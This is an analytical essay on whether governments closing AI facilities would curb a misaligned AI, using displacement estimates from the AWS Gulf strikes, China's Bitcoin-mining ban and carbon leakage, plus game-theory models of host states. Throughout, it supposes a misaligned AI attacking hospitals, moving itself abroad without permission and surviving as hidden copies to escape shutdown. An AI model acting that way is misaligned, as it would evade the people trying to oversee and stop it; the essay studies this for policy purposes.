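The repair estimates kept growing. At the end of April, AWS expected recovery in the UAE to take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still disrupted, and AWS had suspended billing. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* noted that chip shortages could make replacement parts harder to get. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strike, AWS announced that it couldn't recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work on the other two UAE zones was continuing and that AWS promised its next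 update on Bahrain for early 2027.

AWS says most customers had re-established themselves elsewhere by then. That suggests a high displacement rate over six months, but AWS counted customers rather than computing, and it has reason to sound reassuring. The shock was also small for a firm with 39 regions. Finding room for a bank's payment system is much easier than finding 100,000 AI chips, so after a large AI closure, a smaller share of the work would probably move abroad in the same time than in the Gulf case.

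### How a government order differs from an attack

A drone strike comes without notice, but a government can give customers a day or a week to copy their data. Notice would have prevented much of the permanent data loss in the Gulf. But it would also give an operator time to prepare chips abroad to run the model the government wanted to stop. A host government that feared a misaligned AI would therefore be more likely to act without notice, or to forbid transfers in the shutdown order.

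A ban on transfers could slow the movement considerably. After the strikes, AWS was free to help its customers leave, and the UAE's central bank made it easier for some of them by granting waivers. A government trying to contain an AI could refuse such waivers, which would keep the workloads of banks and hospitals in the country. But a ban has little effect on a copy of the AI that is already abroad. The operator's staff in another country could run it on unused chips. The host would need help from the home state or the state where the chips are to prevent that.

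A shutdown order also leaves the equipment intact. Many customers will wait if they expect a site to reopen in a week with their data still on it, whereas AWS was urging its Gulf customers to leave. No one had reason to distrust the work that left the Gulf, since moving a banking app from Dubai to Europe does not make it more dangerous. After a shutdown on safety grounds, however, other operators and governments might refuse to accept the model, depending largely on how convincing the host state's evidence was.

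### Who moves the work

A company that runs its own model decides where to send each request. A user in Dublin can use the same web address as yesterday and get an answer from chips in another country without noticing. If that country already has free chips and a copy of the weights, the switch could take minutes. Large planned moves are slower, as Amazon's multiyear programme suggests. An AI system might also try to move itself without permission.

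Customers who rent machines and run their own software on them generally have to move it themselves. In the Gulf that took days for firms with good backups, and some data never moved. Customers who only use a model can instead switch to a competitor's. The host state loses their business, as it would if the operator moved the work abroad, but the misaligned model doesn't move with them. A closure could therefore cost the host state a lot of income while still reducing the danger, so figures for lost customers are a poor guide to how much of the AI's activity has moved.

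## How much closed activity reappears elsewhere

The displacement rate, D, measures how much of the closed activity has moved abroad:

D = growth abroad caused by the closure ÷ activity closed

If a state hosts a share s of the world total and closes all of it, the world total falls by:

s × (1 − D)

If a state with 20% of the world's AI computing closes its facilities and 70% of that activity reappears elsewhere (a displacement rate of 70%), the world total falls by 20% × 0.3, or 6%. The cut would be the full 20% with no displacement and zero with a rate of 100%. The rate can be negative if the closure leads other governments or operators to stop as well.

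The rate D depends on whether one counts all computing or a single model. For the operator with 45,000 free chips abroad to replace 100,000 closed ones, D is at first at most 45% for computing as a whole, but it could be 100% for a model that the operator prioritizes. A government worried about a particular misaligned AI needs the rate for that model.

D also depends on the time allowed and on what would have happened without the closure. Suppose the closing state has 20 units of AI computing and the rest of the world has 80, and that without the closure both would grow by half over the next year, to 30 and 120. The state closes its facilities, and a year later the rest of the world has 141. Foreign computing has grown by 61 units, about three times what the state switched off, but 40 of those would have been added anyway, so the closure caused only 21. The closure also removed 30 units from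 the state's total, because the state would have had 30 by then. D is therefore 21 ÷ 30, or 70%, and the world total is 6% below the 150 it would have reached.

That total is still 41% higher than on the day of the closure, so a government that looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that it had achieved nothing. But nobody can observe the 30 or the 120, so every estimate of D relies partly on a guess.

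The formula assumes that computing is no more dangerous abroad than at home. If a haven supervises AI badly and each displaced unit of computing does 1.5 times as much harm there, a displacement rate of 70% produces 105% of the harm that the closure removed, so the closure slightly increases total harm.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is probably the most useful precedent for a large closure of computing. Miners use machines to guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the Bitcoin network pays new coins to whoever finds one. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. Large rates are given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Analysts can estimate the worldwide rate from how quickly answers appear, which makes mining much easier to track than AI.

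Working out where the machines are is harder. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, uses location data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their rewards. When Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, presented the centre's figures, the pools covered about 37% of the network. The centre's successive updates give these national shares:

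| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China had lost almost 30 percentage points before the ban, while the United States and Kazakhstan were already gaining.

China's crackdown began in May 2021, when the worldwide hash rate was a record of about 180 EH/s, according to Mellor (2021), in *Bitcoin miners have returned to the record activity they had*. Authorities shut 26 big mining hubs in Sichuan, and industry analysts estimated that more than 70% of China's capacity went offline in one week in June. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, puts the fall in the worldwide rate that month at 38%, roughly China's share just before the crackdown. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022)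 puts the lowest point at 57 EH/s on 27 June, while Mellor puts it at 85 EH/s in July. The difference may come from averaging, since daily estimates vary with miners' luck in finding blocks.

The worldwide hash rate recovered by 20% over July and August 2021. It was back to 175 EH/s by early December and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

The United States gained most. Its mining grew from 43 EH/s in August to 71 in January, with Georgia, Texas and Kentucky the leading states. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests cheap electricity, available buildings and favourable laws as reasons. A destination can run out of capacity or change its policy within months. Kazakhstan, which borders China and is rich in coal, took in many miners at first, but its grid couldn't meet the demand. After repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown, the government raised taxes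 on miners and pursued unregistered ones. In November, one firm, Xive, was already packing its machines into containers and leaving. Mining in Russia, which also seemed an obvious destination, shrank from 14 EH/s to 9 between August and January, perhaps because the central bank wanted to outlaw it.

Reported mining also returned to China itself, jumping from zero in July and August to 30 EH/s in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built that many hidden sites in a month. They think it's more likely that many Chinese miners had carried on in secret, using foreign relay servers to disguise their location, and later felt safe enough to use local ones. Underground miners relied on small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid.

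Some of the apparent move abroad never happened. In the August data, 9% of the world's mining appeared to be in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of little or no real mining. Some Chinese machines may have restarted in China during the summer recovery, which Rauchs had read as a sign that they were restarting overseas.

### What the mining figures imply

These figures allow a rough estimate of D. The starting point is the record of 180 EH/s, with 38% (68 EH/s) in China and 112 EH/s elsewhere. The estimate assumes for now that mining in both places would have stayed flat without the ban. The figures for August and for the first December row accept China's reported closure as accurate. The other two assume that China had 21% of the world total, its reported share in January.

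| Date | World rate (EH/s) | In China | Elsewhere | Growth elsewhere | Closed in China | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2021 | 134 | 0 | 134 | 22 | 68 | 32% |
| December 2021, no covert mining | 175 | 0 | 175 | 63 | 68 | 93% |
| December 2021, with covert mining | 175 | 37 | 138 | 26 | 31 | 84% |
| January 2022, with covert mining | 188 | 40 | 148 | 36 | 28 | 129% |

The rate rises steeply with time, as one would expect when people have to ship machines and find buildings with power. But a result of 129% indicates that the assumption of no growth was wrong and that some of the new mining would have started anyway.

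American mining suggests how much of the growth outside China would have happened without the ban. It grew from 16 EH/s in January 2021 to 26 in June, before most Chinese machines could have arrived, and to 71 the following January. If it had kept adding the same amount each month after June, it would have reached about 41, so a third of the later growth would have happened anyway. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would have reached about 53, and the share would be three-fifths. Applying those shares to all mining outside China lowers the January displacement rate to between 50% and 90%. The true rate is lower still if Chinese mining would also have grown without the ban.

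New machines make displacement harder to measure. The hash rate measures guesses, and a new machine makes many more of them than an old one. When a Texas firm switches on new machines that it ordered before the ban, the worldwide rate rises although no mining has moved from China. But if a manufacturer built those machines for a Chinese customer and sent them to Texas because of the ban, they count as displacement, even though they never ran in China. Both cases raise the hash rate, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

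Some miners evaded the ban within China, so by January only about 28 EH/s of Chinese mining was still closed, or 16% of the original world total. Mining abroad replaced 50% to 90% of that, leaving a lasting cut in world mining of only about 2% to 8% of the pre-ban level. The Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. Before the ban, Chinese miners had moved to Sichuan each rainy season to use its hydropower.

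### How mining differs from AI

A mining machine needs cheap electricity and a modest internet connection. It has no users waiting for a reply and no customer records that might legally have to stay in the country. AI hardware would probably take longer to move, because AI racks are harder to rehouse than mining machines, which Xive could put in containers.

In the first few days, though, an AI model could move faster than mining did. Miners run their machines almost constantly, so they had little idle equipment abroad to replace what shut down in China, whereas an AI operator may already have chips and a copy of the weights elsewhere.

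The incentives also differ. The Bitcoin network issues coins at a roughly fixed pace however many machines compete for them, so when the Chinese miners shut down, the remaining miners automatically earned more and buying machines became more attractive. An AI company abroad gains only if it wins the closed sites' customers, some of whom would wait for the sites to reopen.

A big training site would also have trouble hiding as China's underground miners did, though a small cluster running a copied model might manage it. If chips are scarce, the 50% to 90% of closed mining activity that had reappeared after seven months is probably towards the high end of what to expect for AI computing as a whole. That range could be far too low for a single model.

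### Carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied the same problem for decades. When one region charges companies for their carbon emissions, some production may move to places that don't. The carbon leakage rate is the resulting rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. It is the same ratio as D, with emissions in place of computing.

*Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage, the share of a region's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, averaged 14% without a border charge, and most estimates fell between 5% and 25%. In estimates that included a border charge, which makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing foreign goods, leakage averaged 6% and typically ranged from −5% to 15%.

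Researchers studying actual trade have had trouble finding much leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market caused any in its early years. Permits were cheap then, and exposed industries received many of them free, so companies had little reason to leave. However, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, estimated that commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon contained in the committed countries' imports from uncommitted ones by about 8%. That figure measures growth in imported carbon, not a leakage rate, so it can't be used directly in the formula. Evidence on border charges comes mostly from models, because the EU's charge applies only to goods imported since January 2026.

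AI closures would probably displace much more than 14%. A carbon price raises a steelmaker's costs, but moving a steelworks is very expensive. A closure order stops an AI facility's work completely, and the operator can move much of that work abroad over the network.

But two ideas from this research apply to AI facilities. The first is that leakage can occur without any factory moving. When one region burns less oil, the world price falls and other regions burn more. Similarly, if a state that closed its facilities stopped buying new chips, buyers elsewhere could get theirs sooner or more cheaply. The second is the border charge. A state that closed its facilities could also forbid its residents to use the same model from abroad. A haven would then gain nothing by serving that state's customers, though it could still serve customers elsewhere. The ban would therefore reduce displacement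 more for the United States, which has a large domestic market, than for Ireland, whose sites serve many foreign users.

### Rules on sending data abroad

Data law can also change where companies build. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied laws that limit transfers of personal data abroad. They used a language model to rate each country's law from 0 (no rules) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). A human reviewer independently rated 20 of the laws and agreed with the model on all of them. By 2024, 71 of the 158 countries studied had a law at least as strict as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which rates a 4.

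The study then compared the yearly change in the number of data centres before and after a country adopted such a law, using countries without one at the time as the comparison group. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the laws. Their paths were similar before the laws changed, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

Across all countries, a strict law was followed by about 0.7 extra data centres a year, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect was clearer in countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers and therefore handle a lot of personal data, which gained about 1.3 data centres a year, a third more than before. Richer countries gained about one, on weaker evidence, and poorer countries showed no measurable change. The result for consumer-focused economies stops being statistically significant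 after a correction for testing several groups, unless the researchers also limit the influence of extreme values.

The laws had no effect on cryptocurrency sites, which hold no personal data and whose owners choose locations mainly for the cost of energy and cooling. The contrast suggests that the laws made the difference, rather than a general enthusiasm for data centres.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta also checked whether the new data centres came at the expense of neighbouring countries and found no sign of it. Their test covers only countries in the same region. They say it would detect a shift between Germany and Ireland, but the United Nations scheme they follow puts those two countries in different regions. They didn't test for shifts between continents, which they consider unlikely because distance slows the service. That argument is weaker for AI agents and training runs, which can tolerate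 the delay.

This suggests that rules about data can keep some computing in a country, but it doesn't give a value for D, because these laws attract computing and a closure drives it out. A closing state that enforced such rules would probably keep more of its banks' and hospitals' computing from moving abroad, as happened in the Gulf until regulators granted waivers. The rules would do little to stop an AI agent from moving if it needs no personal data from the host state.

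### American bans on new construction

Local governments in the United States passed 173 data-centre moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year statewide pause in New York (The Week, *Data center ban*, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that other governors and legislatures were hesitant to follow, though most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of the local measures are temporary and give officials time to write standards.

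Local moratoriums have stopped surprisingly little data-centre development. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums were likely to be late. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries, whose analyst Maya Barkin checked the affected projects one by one. The firm's first estimate, in September, was that about 1.5 of 20 gigawatts faced delay. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that the number is so low because most of the projects already had legal protection or wouldn't need the blocked permit until after the pause had ended.

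Even the higher figure is small compared with the 50 gigawatts that Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect companies to add worldwide in 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre forecasts, but it does base this count on individual projects.

TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a count that looks much worse for the industry, with local opposition blocking or delaying 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. The count comes from Data Center Watch, a research initiative that includes any project held up by local opposition, whereas SemiAnalysis looked only at the effect of formal moratoriums. The two counts also use different units. At Van Nieuwerburgh's construction costs, $68 billion would pay for less than two gigawatts with chips included, or about five without them.

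SemiAnalysis's 2.3-gigawatt figure also excludes Texas, the biggest American market, which stopped issuing certain environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. Barkin and colleagues consider a long freeze there the greatest risk to their forecast, because Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity they expect the country to add in 2028. They thought the freeze might end in December or last close to a year. Oregon extended its freeze to air and water permits in October. Most of the American capacity due in 2028 isn't under construction yet, so these measures could delay far more than the earlier local ones did.

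Nobody has measured how much of the delayed building has gone abroad. *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that companies may turn to Latin America, but that is speculation. A developer refused in one county can often build in the next, which keeps the project in the same host state. The moratoriums therefore cannot be used to estimate D, even for new construction.

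## When acting pays, in a model with three host states

The third premise of the argument for waiting is that closing AI facilities hardly reduces the danger if their work moves abroad. Whether the reduction is worth its cost depends on how harm varies with the amount of computing that continues, and on whether other host states also act. A model with three host states and invented numbers can separate these effects.

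### Two games and the weakest-link rule

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states host copies of a misaligned AI, and each can close its facilities or leave them open. The table ranks the four outcomes for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in two games.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both close | 3 | 4 |
| Only the other state closes | 4 | 3 |
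| Neither closes | 2 | 2 |
| Only this state closes | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by staying open, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay open and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had closed. The name comes from a story about two arrested suspects who each do better by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation.

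In the assurance game, or stag hunt, each state's best outcome is for both to close, and its second best is to stay open while the other closes. The prisoner's dilemma reverses that order. In the assurance game, each state therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so it gains by keeping a promise to close if the other keeps its own, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would gain by breaking the promise.

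States in an assurance game may still need a lot of confidence that the others will act. In the encyclopedia's example, a hunter gets 4 for a stag caught with a partner, 3 for a hare caught alone, and nothing if the partner abandons the stag hunt. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the hunter is more than 75% sure that the partner will hunt stag too.

The weakest-link problem concerns how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for the protection that everyone in a group receives:

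- Summation: protection = the total of all efforts
- Weakest link: protection = the smallest effort
- Best shot: protection = the largest effort

If three states contribute 5, 3 and 0, adding the contributions gives 8, the weakest-link rule gives 0 and the best-shot rule gives 5. People generally contribute too little to a shared good, but Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be larger under the best-shot rule and smaller under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can shirk and still enjoy the protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments where people moved one after another. That is mildly encouraging for hosts that must all close to be safe, though they would know much less about each other's costs and intentions than players in a laboratory.

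### No host gains by closing alone

Hosts A, B and C hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's AI computing. If the AI runs at full scale, each state suffers harm of 100, which could stand for billions of dollars. The harm is proportional to the computing still running, so half the computing does 50 to each state. The displacement rate D is 70%, within the range that Bitcoin mining suggested after seven months. A host gains by closing alone if:

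harm × share × (1 − D) > closure cost + first-mover cost

Setting the first-mover cost to zero for now gives:

| Host | Closure cost | Harm avoided by closing alone | Net gain alone | Net gain if all close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | −5 | 80 |
| B | 12 | 9 | −3 | 88 |
| C | 8 | 6 | −2 | 92 |

No host acts alone, although all three would gain a great deal by acting together. Once the last host closes, no host is left to take the displaced work, so a joint closure avoids the full 100.

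Even a lone closure would benefit the group. When A closes, it spares each of the three states 15, or 45 in total, at a cost of 20. B and C could cover A's shortfall of 5 and still be better off.

The result also depends on the values of D and the harm at full scale. Each host would close alone if D were below 60% or the harm at full scale were above about 133. The threshold for D suggests that a short closure can be worthwhile when a long one isn't. Harm and closure costs both grow with time, but D is likely to be low in the first days, unless the harm comes from a single model that its operator prioritizes.

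### Why the smallest host matters

Whether A and B can cooperate depends on C, even though C has only a fifth of the computing. The next table gives the net gains to A and B, in that order, compared with the case where no state closes.

| What A and B do | If C stays open | If C closes |
|---|---|---|
| Both close | 4, 12 | 80, 88 |
| Only A closes | −5, 15 | 1, 21 |
| Only B closes | 9, −3 | 15, 3 |
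| Neither closes | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

If C stays open, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Closing together would leave both better off than doing nothing, but A would rather let B close alone (9 instead of 4), and B would rather let A close alone (15 instead of 12). If C closes, A and B are in an assurance game, where each does best by closing if the other closes.

A doesn't need to be certain of the others. Let p be the probability that B and C both close when A does, and suppose that otherwise neither does. If they close, they remove 15 of the harm by themselves and A's closure removes the remaining 85. If they don't, A's closure removes only 15. A should therefore close if:

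85p + 15(1 − p) > 20

This is true whenever p is above 7%. The thresholds for B and C are about 4% and 3%. They are low because the assumed harm is large compared with the closure costs, and they will rise once acting alone carries a penalty.

The model probably exaggerates how much computing a small haven can absorb. If A and B close together, a 70% displacement rate requires C's computing to grow from 20% to 76% of the old world total, almost four times its original size. If C could only double its computing in the time available, the world total would fall to 40%, and A and B would each gain by closing if the other did, even with C open. Joint action by the biggest hosts may therefore be worthwhile even if some small hosts don't join, as long as the small ones can't expand quickly.

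### If one host goes first

Suppose A closes its facilities despite the expected loss, perhaps because the AI has attacked its hospitals. The displaced work, 35% of the world total, splits 3:2 between B and C in proportion to their size. B now runs 51% of the original world total and C runs 34%.

If B closes and 70% of its work moves on to C, the world total falls by 30% of 51, or 15.3 points. That is worth more than B's closure cost of 12, so B now chooses to close. C is then the only host left, running 69.7% of the old total. It can remove all the remaining harm for 8, so it closes too.

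If B or C closes first, no other host follows, assuming that each host counts only the immediate effect of its own closure. After B closes, A would gain 19.5 from closing at a cost of 20, and C would gain 7.8 at a cost of 8. After C closes, A would gain 17.6 and B 10.6, both less than their costs. B and C are the smaller hosts, and their closures send too little work abroad to change the others' decisions.

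The chain that A starts can easily break. B gains only 3.3 by following, so it stays open if the first-mover cost of acting while C remains open is above 3.3. The chain also depends on work being as hard to move the second time as the first, and an operator that has just prepared its work for one move may find the next one easier. If all the work that came from A moved on to C without loss, B's closure would remove only 9 points, and B would not follow.

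Governments that look further ahead would be more willing to act. If B expects C to close once it is the last host, B can expect its own closure to avoid the whole remaining 85, so it would tolerate a first-mover cost of up to 73. The same reasoning would lead A to follow B. But each government would have to trust the others to think the sequence through and act on it, and a mistake would cause large losses.

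### When havens profit

So far the havens have gained nothing from the work they receive. Now suppose they earn a profit per unit of work, where one unit is all the computing in the world before any closure.

If A and B close together, C receives 0.56 units of displaced work (80% × 70%). If C also closed, it would avoid harm of 76 and lose 8, a net gain of 68. It therefore stays open only if the displaced work brings in a profit of more than 68, or about 121 per unit. C's existing 0.20 units are worth 8, or 40 per unit, so the displaced work would have to be about three times as valuable as its present business. That is possible, because computing would be scarce and C would have no competitors, but it is a demanding condition.

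Much smaller profits would stop B from following A. B would lose the 0.21 units of work it has received from A if it closed, and its gain from following was only 3.3, so a profit of 16 per unit is enough to keep it open. That is less than half of what the hosts' existing facilities are worth to them. Unless B can count on C to close too, profit is a much greater obstacle when hosts act one after another than when they close together.

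A lone holdout might also leave the others worse off than if no one had acted. When A and B close without C, A gains only 4, so it loses overall if its first-mover cost exceeds 4. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this kind of exploitation from ordinary free riding. His main example is disarmament, where one armed holdout can subjugate everyone who has disarmed. A host that feared being left worse off by a holdout would want more than a majority of the computing power covered before it closed.

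### Harm that depends on one copy or a minimum scale

The assumption of proportional harm may be wrong, because a single surviving copy might be able to do all the damage, or the AI might need a great deal of computing to do any. The next table gives the harm to each state in three cases, using the same displacement rate and simultaneous closures.

| Hosts that close | Computing left (% of old total) | Proportional harm | Harm if one copy is enough | Harm if the AI needs 80% of the old total |
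|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 91 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 85 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| B and C | 85 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| A and C | 79 | 79 | 100 | 0 |
| A and B | 76 | 76 | 100 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one copy is enough, the hosts face a pure weakest-link problem. Premise 3 is then correct for any host acting alone, and even two hosts closing together achieve nothing.

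The hosts also need more confidence in each other. A gives up 20 by closing and avoids a loss of 100 only if B and C close too, so it needs at least a 20% chance that both will. If B and C decide independently, each must be at least 45% likely to close, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. With nine other hosts, each would have to be about 84% likely. A hidden copy outside all the known facilities would defeat even a complete closure. Even if A were certain that B and C would close, it should stay open if it thought such a copy was more than 80% likely to survive.

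A minimum scale creates different incentives. In the table's example, A has to close, but it needs only one partner. B and C would each prefer the other to join, so both might wait. An agreement could prevent this by naming C, whose closure cost is lower, and having B contribute to that cost.

Acting quickly is also more useful if the AI needs a minimum scale to do harm. If A closes alone, half the world's computing stops at once, and the total stays below the 80% threshold as long as the displacement rate is below 60%. A might gain weeks or months in which the AI can do no harm, but growth elsewhere would gradually bring the total back up to the threshold. If A and B closed together, the remaining 76% would pass 80% in less than seven weeks at a growth rate of 50% a year.

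If the minimum were 90%, A could prevent all the harm by closing alone, at a cost of 20. If it were 70%, all three would have to close. When any two hosts close, enough work moves to the third to keep the total at 76% or more, so the weakest-link problem returns for a wide range of minimum scales.

### What models of the AI race add

Most game theory about AI concerns the race to build more powerful systems. It addresses the similar problem of whether restraint pays when a rival might carry on.

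Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost on both, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

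(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > shared cost

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and x is 20%. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize from 70 to 88. If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the cost is 30, they are in an assurance game, and normal development by both is stable.

In RAND's model, the full shared harm occurs as soon as one country accelerates. Once its rival has accelerated, a country can't make itself safer by holding back, so neither country ever holds back alone, however great the harm. Likewise, a host can't make itself safer by acting alone if one surviving copy is enough to cause the full harm. If the harm is proportional, a host may act alone when the danger is great enough.

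The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar division using the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds a superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds alone either wins or brings about a disaster that ruins everyone. Building alone beats mutual restraint only if:

probability of disaster < value of winning ÷ (value of winning + loss from disaster)

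If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 10%. Above it, the race is an assurance game. How bad it would be to lose to a rival affects how much assurance each side needs, but not where the line falls. A commenter objects that leaders might value victory much more highly, for instance if they expected superintelligence to cure ageing. If they valued it as much as they feared disaster, the line would rise to 50%.

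Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, given that states put survival first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the case of a country that pauses while its rival races. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they compare the harm of catastrophe with the benefit of winning safely. Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. Once the harm is about 1.6 times the benefit, each country pauses if its rival does. Once it is about 8.9 times the benefit, each country pauses even if its rival races.

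Between those thresholds, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. When the rivals are unevenly matched, there can also be a world of Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The three-host model has the same pair of thresholds. If the full-scale harm is below about 24, A does not close even alongside B and C, because its own closure saves less than 20. If the harm is above about 133, each host closes alone. An agreement between the hosts changes the outcome only in the wide range between these figures.

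Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find three similar ranges of risk for two profit-seeking firms that continually adjust their speed. At low risk the firms race, at high risk racing by both is no longer stable, and in between either racing or restraint can last. The boundaries depend on how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, how much its rival's progress lowers them, and how fast safety research advances. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, because the rival keeps racing afterwards. In the high-risk range, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

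All of these models weigh a shared disaster against a private gain, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper leaves out the harm from misaligned AI because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a more distant one. That reasonably describes how some governments think about the race, but it fits a decision to close AI facilities poorly, because by then the AI may already be attacking hospitals.

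### From racing to closing

A government deciding whether to close facilities has less to gain from holding out than a government in a race, which hopes for a lasting economic or military advantage. A haven that keeps its facilities open gets extra business from running an AI that may be attacking its own citizens. This makes an assurance game more likely, unless the haven thinks its copies of the AI are safe or the closure also stops useful AI unrelated to the danger.

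In that last case, a state that closes alone might fall behind its rivals militarily, which the model can represent as a first-mover cost. Suppose A loses 60 if it closes while B and C stay open, and nothing extra if they close too. To justify closing, A then needs a 50% probability of joint closure, up from 7%. An order that stops only the dangerous AI model would keep this cost down.

Racing countries also have more time to influence each other than hosts facing an AI that is already spreading. In a version of RAND's model with many rounds, countries can support restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side does. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat works better when AGI seems far off and cautious development brings a good income in the meantime. The hosts might have a few days, too little time to build a reputation or punish a holdout. In *Equilibrium Strategies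 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate as the race continues and suggests that these could create conditions for cooperation, but waiting for the danger to grow is a worse plan in an emergency.

Secrecy is a problem in both settings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, restraint therefore breaks down if firms can hide their progress for too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside the firms. Hosts could similarly exchange inspectors, who would need to confirm that the original facilities had closed and look for restarted copies.

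### Testing the assumptions

The three-host model assumes that every state suffers equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm can fall on countries other than the one where a system was built, but it may not fall evenly. A small host with few connected hospitals and factories might suffer much less than its neighbours. When A and B close and C earns nothing from the displaced work, C joins them if its own full-scale harm is above about 11. If the displaced work is worth 40 per unit to C, the same as C's existing business, C joins only if that harm is above 40.

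Governments also don't know each other's costs, and even the cost of idling one large campus is uncertain by a factor of two. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies a weakest-link problem in which each party knows only its own costs. Several outcomes are stable, and even the best is inefficient. For example, C might be willing to close while A stays open because it wrongly believes C's costs are prohibitive. Their later paper on the same problem, *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (2019), finds that everyone benefits if just one party's costs are likely to be lower. That supports subsidising a reluctant host, although the promise of a subsidy would give every host a reason to exaggerate its costs.

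Treating a government as one decision-maker hides other obstacles. A finance ministry may worry about tax revenue while a security agency worries about the AI, and Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party facing an election may favour short-term choices that are bad for the country. Suppose A's cabinet gives the harm only a fifth of its true weight because most of it would come after the next election. In the model, A then counts the harm as 20 and refuses to close even if B and C do.

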